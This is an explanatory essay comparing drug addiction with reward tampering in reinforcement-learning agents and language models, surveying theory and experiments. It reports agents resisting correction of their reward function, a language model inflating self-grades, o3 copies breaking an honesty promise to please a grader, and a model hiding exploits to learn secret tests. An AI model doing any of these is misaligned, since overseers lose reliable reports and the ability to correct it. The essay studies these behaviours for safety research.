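As before, S is the state of the world and Θ is the settings of the reward function. The paper's first claim is that the standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its later settings, because it can gain by changing them. The later settings don't appear in the second sum.

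Later reward functions still matter indirectly, because they determine what the agent will want later. An agent might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is updated, push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that plan differently when such a change is coming. One predicts that its later self will follow the later reward function. The other plans as if its later self will still want what it wants now.

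The earlier gridworld, with one diamond and two rocks, shows the difference. The agent starts with the wrong reward function, which gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond.

| What the agent does | Observed reward per step | Starting function's score, change taken into account | Starting function's score, change ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, who corrects the settings | 1 | −1 | 2 |
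| Avoids the user | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids the user and flips the diamond setting | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The standard agent flips the setting. The agent that takes the change into account avoids both the user and the settings, and keeps collecting rocks. The agent that ignores the change expects to bring in two rocks whatever happens, so it has no reason to avoid the user or visit the settings. In the paper's version of the board, it meets the user on its way and then collects diamonds, as intended.

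The second and third claims generalise this. The only instrumental goal an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it if the agent takes changes to that function into account, while an agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence the function. Both claims assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the later settings. The claim about preservation also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next.

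People don't fully meet these conditions. Someone may drink at a business dinner because visible relaxation makes others more trusting, so the change in the drinker's reward system affects the world directly. Some people also want to feel good later, by whatever means. A present reward function that assigns value to high future rewards, whatever produces them, would also assign value to taking the drug.

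The two variants treat medical drugs differently. Suppose a painkiller taken for an operation brings relief worth 3 but has a 10% chance of changing the patient's reward function. The patient would then spend years seeking the drug, which is worth −50 under the present function. A patient who takes this change into account values the painkiller at 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2 and declines it. A patient who ignores the change assumes they will still want what they want now, and so will stop after the operation. They count only the 3 and take the painkiller, risking addiction without seeking it.

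Everitt and colleagues say the better variant depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that some learning algorithms may naturally behave like one variant. Q-learning, which values each action as if the best action will follow it, may ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, which values each action by what the agent actually does next, may take them into account.

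| What the drug changes | Planner that maximises observed reward | Planner that uses its present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Seeks it | No reason to seek it |
| The information the reward function reads | Seeks it | Seeks it |
| Neither (the drug is rewarding in the ordinary way) | Seeks it | Seeks it |
| δ, V or the state representation alone | Normally no reason to seek it | Normally no reason to seek it |

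The design therefore matters only if the drug changes the reward function. To stop an agent from falsifying the function's inputs, the designer has to add something else, such as rewards based on beliefs.

### Refusing heroin

Most people believe heroin is intensely rewarding, but most never try it. This looks like evidence that intelligent agents don't automatically chase reward. The blog post *You misunderstand wireheading* similarly observes that few people seem eager to press a button that would bring endless bliss.

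Tomasik's explanation is that such agents score an action by the standards they hold before taking it. If they used the standards they would have afterwards, they could get a high score by choosing an action that changes those standards. Tomasik's main example adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine into one that makes its users believe that they, their families and the world are perfectly happy. Suppose a parent's utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. The parent's happiness is now 5 and each child's is 6, for a total of 11. In the machine the parent's happiness would rise to 10, but the neglected children's would fall to 0. The parent refuses because the total would be 10 by their present beliefs, even though once inside they would believe that each child's happiness was also 10 and calculate a total of 20.

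This is a reasonable account of how people talk about the machine, but there are several other possible explanations for why they refuse heroin. A planner that maximized only its own total R would also refuse if it expected a few months of pleasure followed by years of illness and poverty. In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, a healthy person with no unmet need has little to gain from a dose, because reward comes from relieving a need. The blog post argues that people feel no pull towards an electrode because their brains have never trained on one.

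People can also lower the value they assign to something by reasoning, without receiving a new reward. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. Reading about heroin might likewise make someone want it less. On this view, a reward is evidence about what is valuable, and other evidence can outweigh it.

A cheap, harmless and permanent drug would be a better test, because a planner that maximised its own R would take it, while one that cared about its children by its present standards might not. No such drug exists, but what people do accept gives a hint. Tomasik reports a friend's remark that junk food, films and video games are already moving society towards wireheading. Most of these work through the senses, giving an unchanged reward system something more attractive to respond to, so a planner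 that uses its present reward function would accept them too. But they are also much safer than heroin, and that may fully explain why people accept them more readily.

### After the first doses

Judging by the present reward function helps only while that function is still the right one. Suppose repeated cocaine use has raised a user's setpoint from 10 to 13, as in Keramati and colleagues' model, and treatment would bring it back to 10. A treated self that keeps its level at 10 would have a permanent unmet need according to the user's current reward function, with a drive of (13 − 10)² = 9. A user who takes the change into account therefore has a reason to avoid the clinic and keep the raised setpoint, just as the gridworld agent avoids the person who would correct it. A user who ignores the change won't resist treatment but has no reason to seek it.

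Many drug users look for a way to stop. This suggests that the standard by which they judge their lives is at least partly intact, which fits a fault in the prediction error δ or the value function V better than a changed reward function. This is only modest evidence, since a user with a changed reward function might still want to stop because of the harm the drug causes.

If the fault is update corruption, the reward function never changes, so there is nothing for the design to protect. The planner still correctly calculates that the drug brings 1 and the alternative 2. The trouble is that stored values also influence what people do. Suppose a choice depends on a weighted average of the stored value V, with weight w, and the planner's own estimate. The agent then prefers the drug when

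wV + (1 − w) × 1 > 2

which means V > 1 + 1/w. If habit and planning count equally, this happens once V passes 3, after about 840 doses in Redish's original model. If habit counts for only a tenth, V has to pass 11, which takes about 4,040 doses. With a V that grows forever, any weight on habit is eventually enough. With a V that levels off, a strong enough planner can hold out.

A planner may also use the stored values, V, because few agents can calculate every consequence of a plan. It can look a few steps ahead and use V for the rest. Suppose V is 4 for the dealer's street and 2 for a restaurant. A planner that looks ahead only to its arrival picks the street. One that looks a step further, to the drug and the meal, finds rewards of 1 and 2 and picks the restaurant. So planning doesn't automatically protect an exposed agent, and a tired or hurried one may be in more danger because it doesn't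 look as far ahead.

Another of Everitt and colleagues' designs would help if the drug has changed the reward function. The agent works out which reward function it would have now if it had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start, and it pursues that one. For a drug user, this means asking what they would want if they had never taken the drug. The answer might lead them to treatment even if their present reward function ranked it low. But if the drug has corrupted only V, the user already has the right reward function, so this design would leave the wrong habits in place.

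### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the planned route is a serious danger for advanced agents. Their idealised agent must learn its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward because something in the world has pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. No observation can refute that conclusion, and the agent then has an incentive to take control of the reward.

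In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit all the evidence until the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which gives the agent a reason to control what the camera sees.

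Whether the experiment is worth doing depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the camera determines its reward, in which case controlling the camera would add 0.5 per step. Suppose also that doing the experiment reduces its total reward by 1. An agent that considers only its next five rewards expects to gain 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25, which is less than 1, so it doesn't do the experiment. An agent that considers its next 1,000 rewards expects to gain 50, so it does.

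In the interview, Cohen goes through the full argument's six assumptions. A drug is in some ways like the piece of paper, because it may bring the reward without the food. One can therefore ask whether each assumption holds for people and drugs.

| Assumption about the agent | People and drugs |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do | Holds for informed people, though simulated addicts form none |
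| It plans rationally and values information | Holds for Becker and Murphy's addict, but not for a temporal-difference learner |
| It doesn't start out nearly certain that reward depends on the outcome and not the signal | Probably holds, since people can learn about drugs from others |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | Doubtful, because a dose may change the person who takes it |
| It has some way to take control of its reward | Holds in part, because people can buy drugs but can't easily secure a lifelong supply |
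| It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it | Doubtful, because the opponents are other people |

The most interesting failure is that of the fourth assumption, that the agent loses little by experimenting. Cohen says on the podcast Hear This Idea that a brilliant agent can usually find such an experiment. Putting a piece of paper in front of a camera is one, and it leaves the agent's way of learning unchanged. But a dose that falsifies δ also alters the values of whoever takes it, so a person has a good reason not to run the test. An artificial agent whose planning is separate from the updates might not have that reason.

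The argument also requires the drug to raise R. Cohen's idealised agent would lose interest in a drug that falsified only δ, whereas Redish's addict would keep taking it. The two would probably also behave differently with a drug that did raise R. Cohen expects a capable agent to secure its reward for the long term, because careless tampering would soon get it shut down. By analogy, a planner that wanted heroin would protect its health, income and supply. Many addicted people lose all three, which looks more like a result of training than of planning, although poverty and the law make careful planning hard.

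Cohen himself describes agents to which the argument does not apply. A chess program would have to model a computer on Earth that scores its games before it could consider interfering with the score. That model is so much more complicated than "winning brings reward" that the program would never spend time on it. The argument also does not apply to a short-sighted agent, as the calculation above suggests.

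### Whether trained agents aim at reward

The safety researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming the agent's goal. An interviewer on Hear This Idea explains such views by comparing training to dog breeding. A breeder who keeps picking the best dog in each litter ends up with dogs that do the task well, though none of them ever learns about the selection process. *You misunderstand wireheading* says that a trained agent does what used to bring reward and needn't think about reward when it acts.

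Addiction models support much of this, because the reward R affects a temporal-difference learner's behaviour only through the prediction error δ. Redish's simulated addict comes to prefer the smaller reward, and reward maximisation can't explain that preference.

The same models show why this isn't very reassuring. A learner that doesn't aim at reward won't go looking for the drug, but it will probably find it if it tries actions at random. If it tries the drug with probability 1% at each choice, the chance that it still hasn't tried it after 500 choices is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Its indifference to reward doesn't protect it once it has found the drug.

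People disagree about how widely Turner's claim applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports that the writer Gwern thinks many reinforcement learning algorithms aim at reward. It seems best to decide this for each algorithm separately. A planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted R is designed to aim at R, while the actor in an actor-critic model isn't. If Redish is right that people have both a deliberative system and a habit system, there may be no single answer for people.

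Cohen replies on Hear This Idea that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes. An agent that has to do well at one unfamiliar video game after another must watch something, such as the score, and treat it as evidence about what to aim for. The agent could interfere with that evidence, whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen accepts that a system trained for a narrow task may simply pursue the task. His reply is convincing for an agent that plans in unfamiliar environments, but it doesn't apply to a simple learner that repeats what worked.

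Cohen also points out that an algorithm can train an agent on imagined situations, which makes planned and trained tampering harder to distinguish. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a drug will bring R = 5 and trains its stored values on imagined doses. With η = 0.1, ten imagined doses raise V to 3.3, so the agent acquires a habit-like pull towards a drug it has never taken. If the drug instead brings R = 1 and chemically falsifies δ, imagined doses lack the chemical effect and can't raise V above 1, so the agent could become hooked on the false prediction error only by taking the drug.

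### How much one exposure changes

*AGI and Wireheading*, an online discussion of brain-like artificial intelligence, treats wireheading and addiction as the same kind of trap. Before a person tries wireheading, their brain has only a weak, indirect prediction that it will feel good, and worry about neglecting their family can outweigh that prediction. After one try, the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help select actions) have learned that the thought "I am going to wirehead" leads to an enormous reward, and they constantly promote that thought. Addiction is then an attractor, a state that an agent may have no tendency to enter but tends to stay in once there.

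In the addiction models, exposure matters, but one exposure is not necessarily enough. With η = 0.1, a first dose with R = 5 raises V to only 0.5, below juice at 1, and V passes 1 on the third dose. For a single dose to overtake juice, R would have to exceed 10. Redish's drug needs hundreds of doses to overtake a natural reward twice as large, so an agent that tried it a few times would usually return to the alternative. A direct electrode might well be rewarding enough to trap an agent at once, or the brain might learn faster from very large rewards, but an ordinary drug could leave a long period in which the agent can still turn back.

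*AGI and Wireheading* concludes that designers can't give a "baby" artificial intelligence easy access to its reward channel, because the AI would try the channel immediately and then do nothing else. Waiting to give access until the agent can plan makes sense if the agent judges the channel by its present reward function, as the parent who refuses the experience machine does. If the agent maximises observed reward, waiting makes things worse, because a more capable agent will be better at reaching the channel and keeping control of it.

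## Experiments with artificial learners that can tamper

Metoyer ran an approximate test of the warning that an untrained AI given access to its reward channel will use it at once and then do nothing else. From the start of training, small artificial agents had an action that relieved all their internal needs. Most of them never learned their task, but they didn't become compulsive tamperers either.

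### An agent that can reset its needs

In the main task, DoorKey, an agent on an 8×8 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and slightly less the longer it takes. Since an agent early in training seldom reaches the goal, Metoyer added a reward for drive reduction. The agent has three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and stays between 0 and 1. The drive is the sum of their squares.

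In half of the DoorKey comparison, one otherwise useless action set all three needs to zero. Metoyer classes this reset as reward-input tampering.

The agents learned with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. Its actor learns from the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted and serves the same purpose as δ. PPO usually rescales the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard size. Metoyer ran DoorKey with and without this step, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

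| Task | Growth of each need per step | Advantages rescaled | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the reset, the agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. They also failed every run of KeyCorridor, a similar task that ends with picking up a ball. With rescaling on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. The extra reward therefore helped agents that could not produce it themselves, but agents that could did worse than those with no extra reward.

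### Why tampering should not have displaced the task

Pressing the reset did not earn more reward than opening doors, so higher reward doesn't explain the behavior. At the start of an episode the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the total relief can't exceed this starting drive, with or without discounting. The reset doesn't raise the limit, because it only makes the next drive zero.

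Suppose an agent presses immediately and collects the whole 0.75. It then waits ten steps while each need grows by 1/160 per step, so the drive rises to 3 × (10/160)², or about 0.012. The agent loses that much reward while waiting, and its next press only gives it back.

An episode without success is therefore worth at most 0.75. To measure the value of success, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each task. The typical DoorKey solution took 17 steps. An agent that presses the reset, walks to the goal and perhaps presses again just before reaching it collects at least 1.46 on every DoorKey layout, even after discounting. The best policy tampers once or twice an episode and also solves the task.

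The incentive to tamper is also tiny. On a simplified grid with needs growing at 1/160, the reset adds only 0.012 to the best total, because the agent relieves most of its needs on the way to the goal. These agents lost far more than they could have gained from tampering. Everitt and colleagues' analysis would correctly find an incentive here, but it describes only the potential gain.

### What the agents learned instead

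The agents picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. Their choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10% when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when the needs grew faster.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses the reset so often that its needs stay low, so it collects most of the available relief without learning anything. When it does reach the goal by chance, that one success has to compete with a constant stream of small rewards and losses from the needs. The replays fit the first half of this explanation, since the trained agents collected 93 to 96% of the maximum relief. Metoyer also cites an older experiment with a similar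 outcome, in which an agent rewarded for surprise learned far more slowly when it had a television with changeable channels. Surprise had no upper limit, though, so watching television could have been the better choice.

Charging for each press restored the task. The runs below used needs that grow at 1/160, with rescaling on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
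| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per press would leave the task unsolved in most runs. The first press still brings a net 0.65, so it remains immediately rewarding. But a random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode, for a total penalty of 9.1, about twelve times the most relief it could collect. The penalty probably worked by making aimless pressing a net loss.

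The result resembles addiction in that the agents relieved their needs directly and neglected what those needs were meant to encourage. They also got about 0.7 per episode when they could have got 1.46 or more, much as Redish's simulated addict chooses the smaller reward.

The mechanism differs from the one in Redish's model, however, because the agent's prediction errors are correct for the reward it receives. The value of relief can't grow beyond 0.75, and a modest penalty was enough to stop the pressing, whereas Redish's addict becomes harder to deter with every dose. Most of these agents also had no learned behavior to abandon, because they got relief without learning the task. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

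### Language models that grade themselves

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Language models increasingly evaluate their own work during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting made tampering much easier by using the model's own grade as its reward.

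They first give a condition under which tampering is always the best choice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action available in every state always brings 1, and no honest action brings more than some limit below 1. An honest action then immediately loses at least the difference between 1 and that limit, and can't make it up later because no future is better than receiving 1 forever. For example, with a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.8, constant tampering is worth 10, while one honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Metoyer's reset doesn't meet this condition, since it brings a high reward only once.

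The experiment used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds. In the first condition, the reward was an outside score of the answer. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade set the reward.

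When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the outside score was about 0.05. Models rewarded by the outside score reached about 0.20 on it. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average outside score, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. So control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92, and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest.

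Even the 0.55 may overstate the overconfidence, because the outside score was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation with self-graded reward was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and learn the task at the same time.

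Here the tampering corrupts R. In the formal model, the grade is an observation that the reward function passes on unchanged, so this is another case of reward-input tampering, provided the designers meant the grade to be honest. The learning rule works normally. It subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new one, so once every grade is near 1, the average is also near 1 and the error is close to zero. Inflated grades therefore act like a drug with a large R, which the learner comes to expect.

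*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a more recent toy project in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rewarded each of its own answers from 0 to 9. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training didn't directly favour high ratings. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one spoke like a party loyalist, and one wrote in its answer that the draft deserved "a full Band 10/10".

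Zhong's set-up comes closer to changing the reward function than Africa and Ting's does. The model being trained also gives the ratings, so every update can change how it rates the next answer. No outside standard keeps the ratings consistent, which may be why the runs drifted so far apart.

### Whether training makes a model aim at its grader

Africa and Ting's models might have learned to give high grades without representing reward, as Turner's argument would suggest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models aim at reward, or at least at the judgement of the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. A model that aims for its grader's approval usually behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend. Their behaviour differs only if the model believes that the grader scores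 highly something other than what the developers intend.

The team therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more closely the two copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

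Changing only the belief about the grader would not have been enough, because in early trials, models that read about one authority's preference often inferred that the others shared it. A model might then write code the way the grader liked because it thought users liked it too. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

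They then applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
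| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier copy and multiplied them by about 68 in the later one. With that belief, the later copy broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it read any documents. The documents mainly affected the later copy by making it keep its promise more often when honesty seemed to be rewarded.

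Across 14 coding tests, the later copies also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences between other authorities changed little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

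In these tests, the researchers corrupted the model's beliefs but not its reward process. The later o3 copies responded to rewards they had only read about, which Redish's simulated addict can't do. A model like that could be drawn to a new way of raising its reward before trying it. Højmark and colleagues point to signs of such behaviour outside their tests. In an evaluation by METR, which tests AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests.

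Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that pleases its grader to avoid modification or to gain influence later.

### How unrewarded traits spread

Nobody rewarded o3 for caring about its grader as such, which raises the question of why that tendency would grow. For questions of this kind, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training methods and models.

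Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related result, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in a model's responses,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, ω is the factor by which one update changes that response's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and an update makes correct ones 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely. If 60% of the correct responses and 40% of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user, the share of all responses that agree with the hint rises from 50% to 52%, although the reward depends only on correctness.

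Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, and the reward again depended only on the right answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Guessing among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by trusting such hints. The equation closely tracked the change. The reward was accurate and no part of the learning process was faulty; the model had learned to rely on a cue that was useful in training.

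Reward-seeking could spread in a similar way. If a model trains in 100 environments, a trick that works in one of them earns reward in only 1% of its training, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of them. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, finds in a toy model that a greater variety of environments can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. Højmark and colleagues also expect more reinforcement learning to favour reward-seeking, because it scores well in many environments.

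### Falsifying the advantage itself

None of these experiments is an artificial version of Redish's drug, because none corrupts the advantage while leaving the reward and its inputs intact. The closest is Metoyer's comparison of runs with and without rescaling, in agents that had no reset.

When needs grew quickly, many of these agents spent whole episodes dropping the key and picking it up again. This relieved one need but left the other two near their maximum, and the agents whose needs grew fastest averaged a total of −0.94 on the test layouts. The behavior looks more compulsive than anything the agents with the reset did. At a growth rate of 1/40, it occurred in 27 of 60 DoorKey runs with rescaling and in none of 60 without. In a later comparison, it occurred in 9 of 20 runs with rescaling and in none of 20 without.

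So how the error signal is treated can determine whether an agent falls into a losing habit, even when the reward is accurate. But rescaling applies to every action in the batch, whereas the drug in Redish's model falsifies only the errors that accompany a dose. The habit also did not last in KeyCorridor, where every agent eventually solved the task.

A direct test would be easy to build. The experimenter could take an action that does nothing and, whenever the agent chose it, replace the advantage A with

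max{A, 0} + D

The reward would stay the same. The experimenter would have to add D after any rescaling, because PPO normally subtracts the batch average from its advantage estimates, and that subtraction would cancel D if the agent pressed at every step.

Metoyer's penalty for pressing could then distinguish the two faults. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore the task when agents falsified their needs. With a false advantage, the same penalty would make A more negative, but the formula would discard the negative part, so the agent would keep learning to press.
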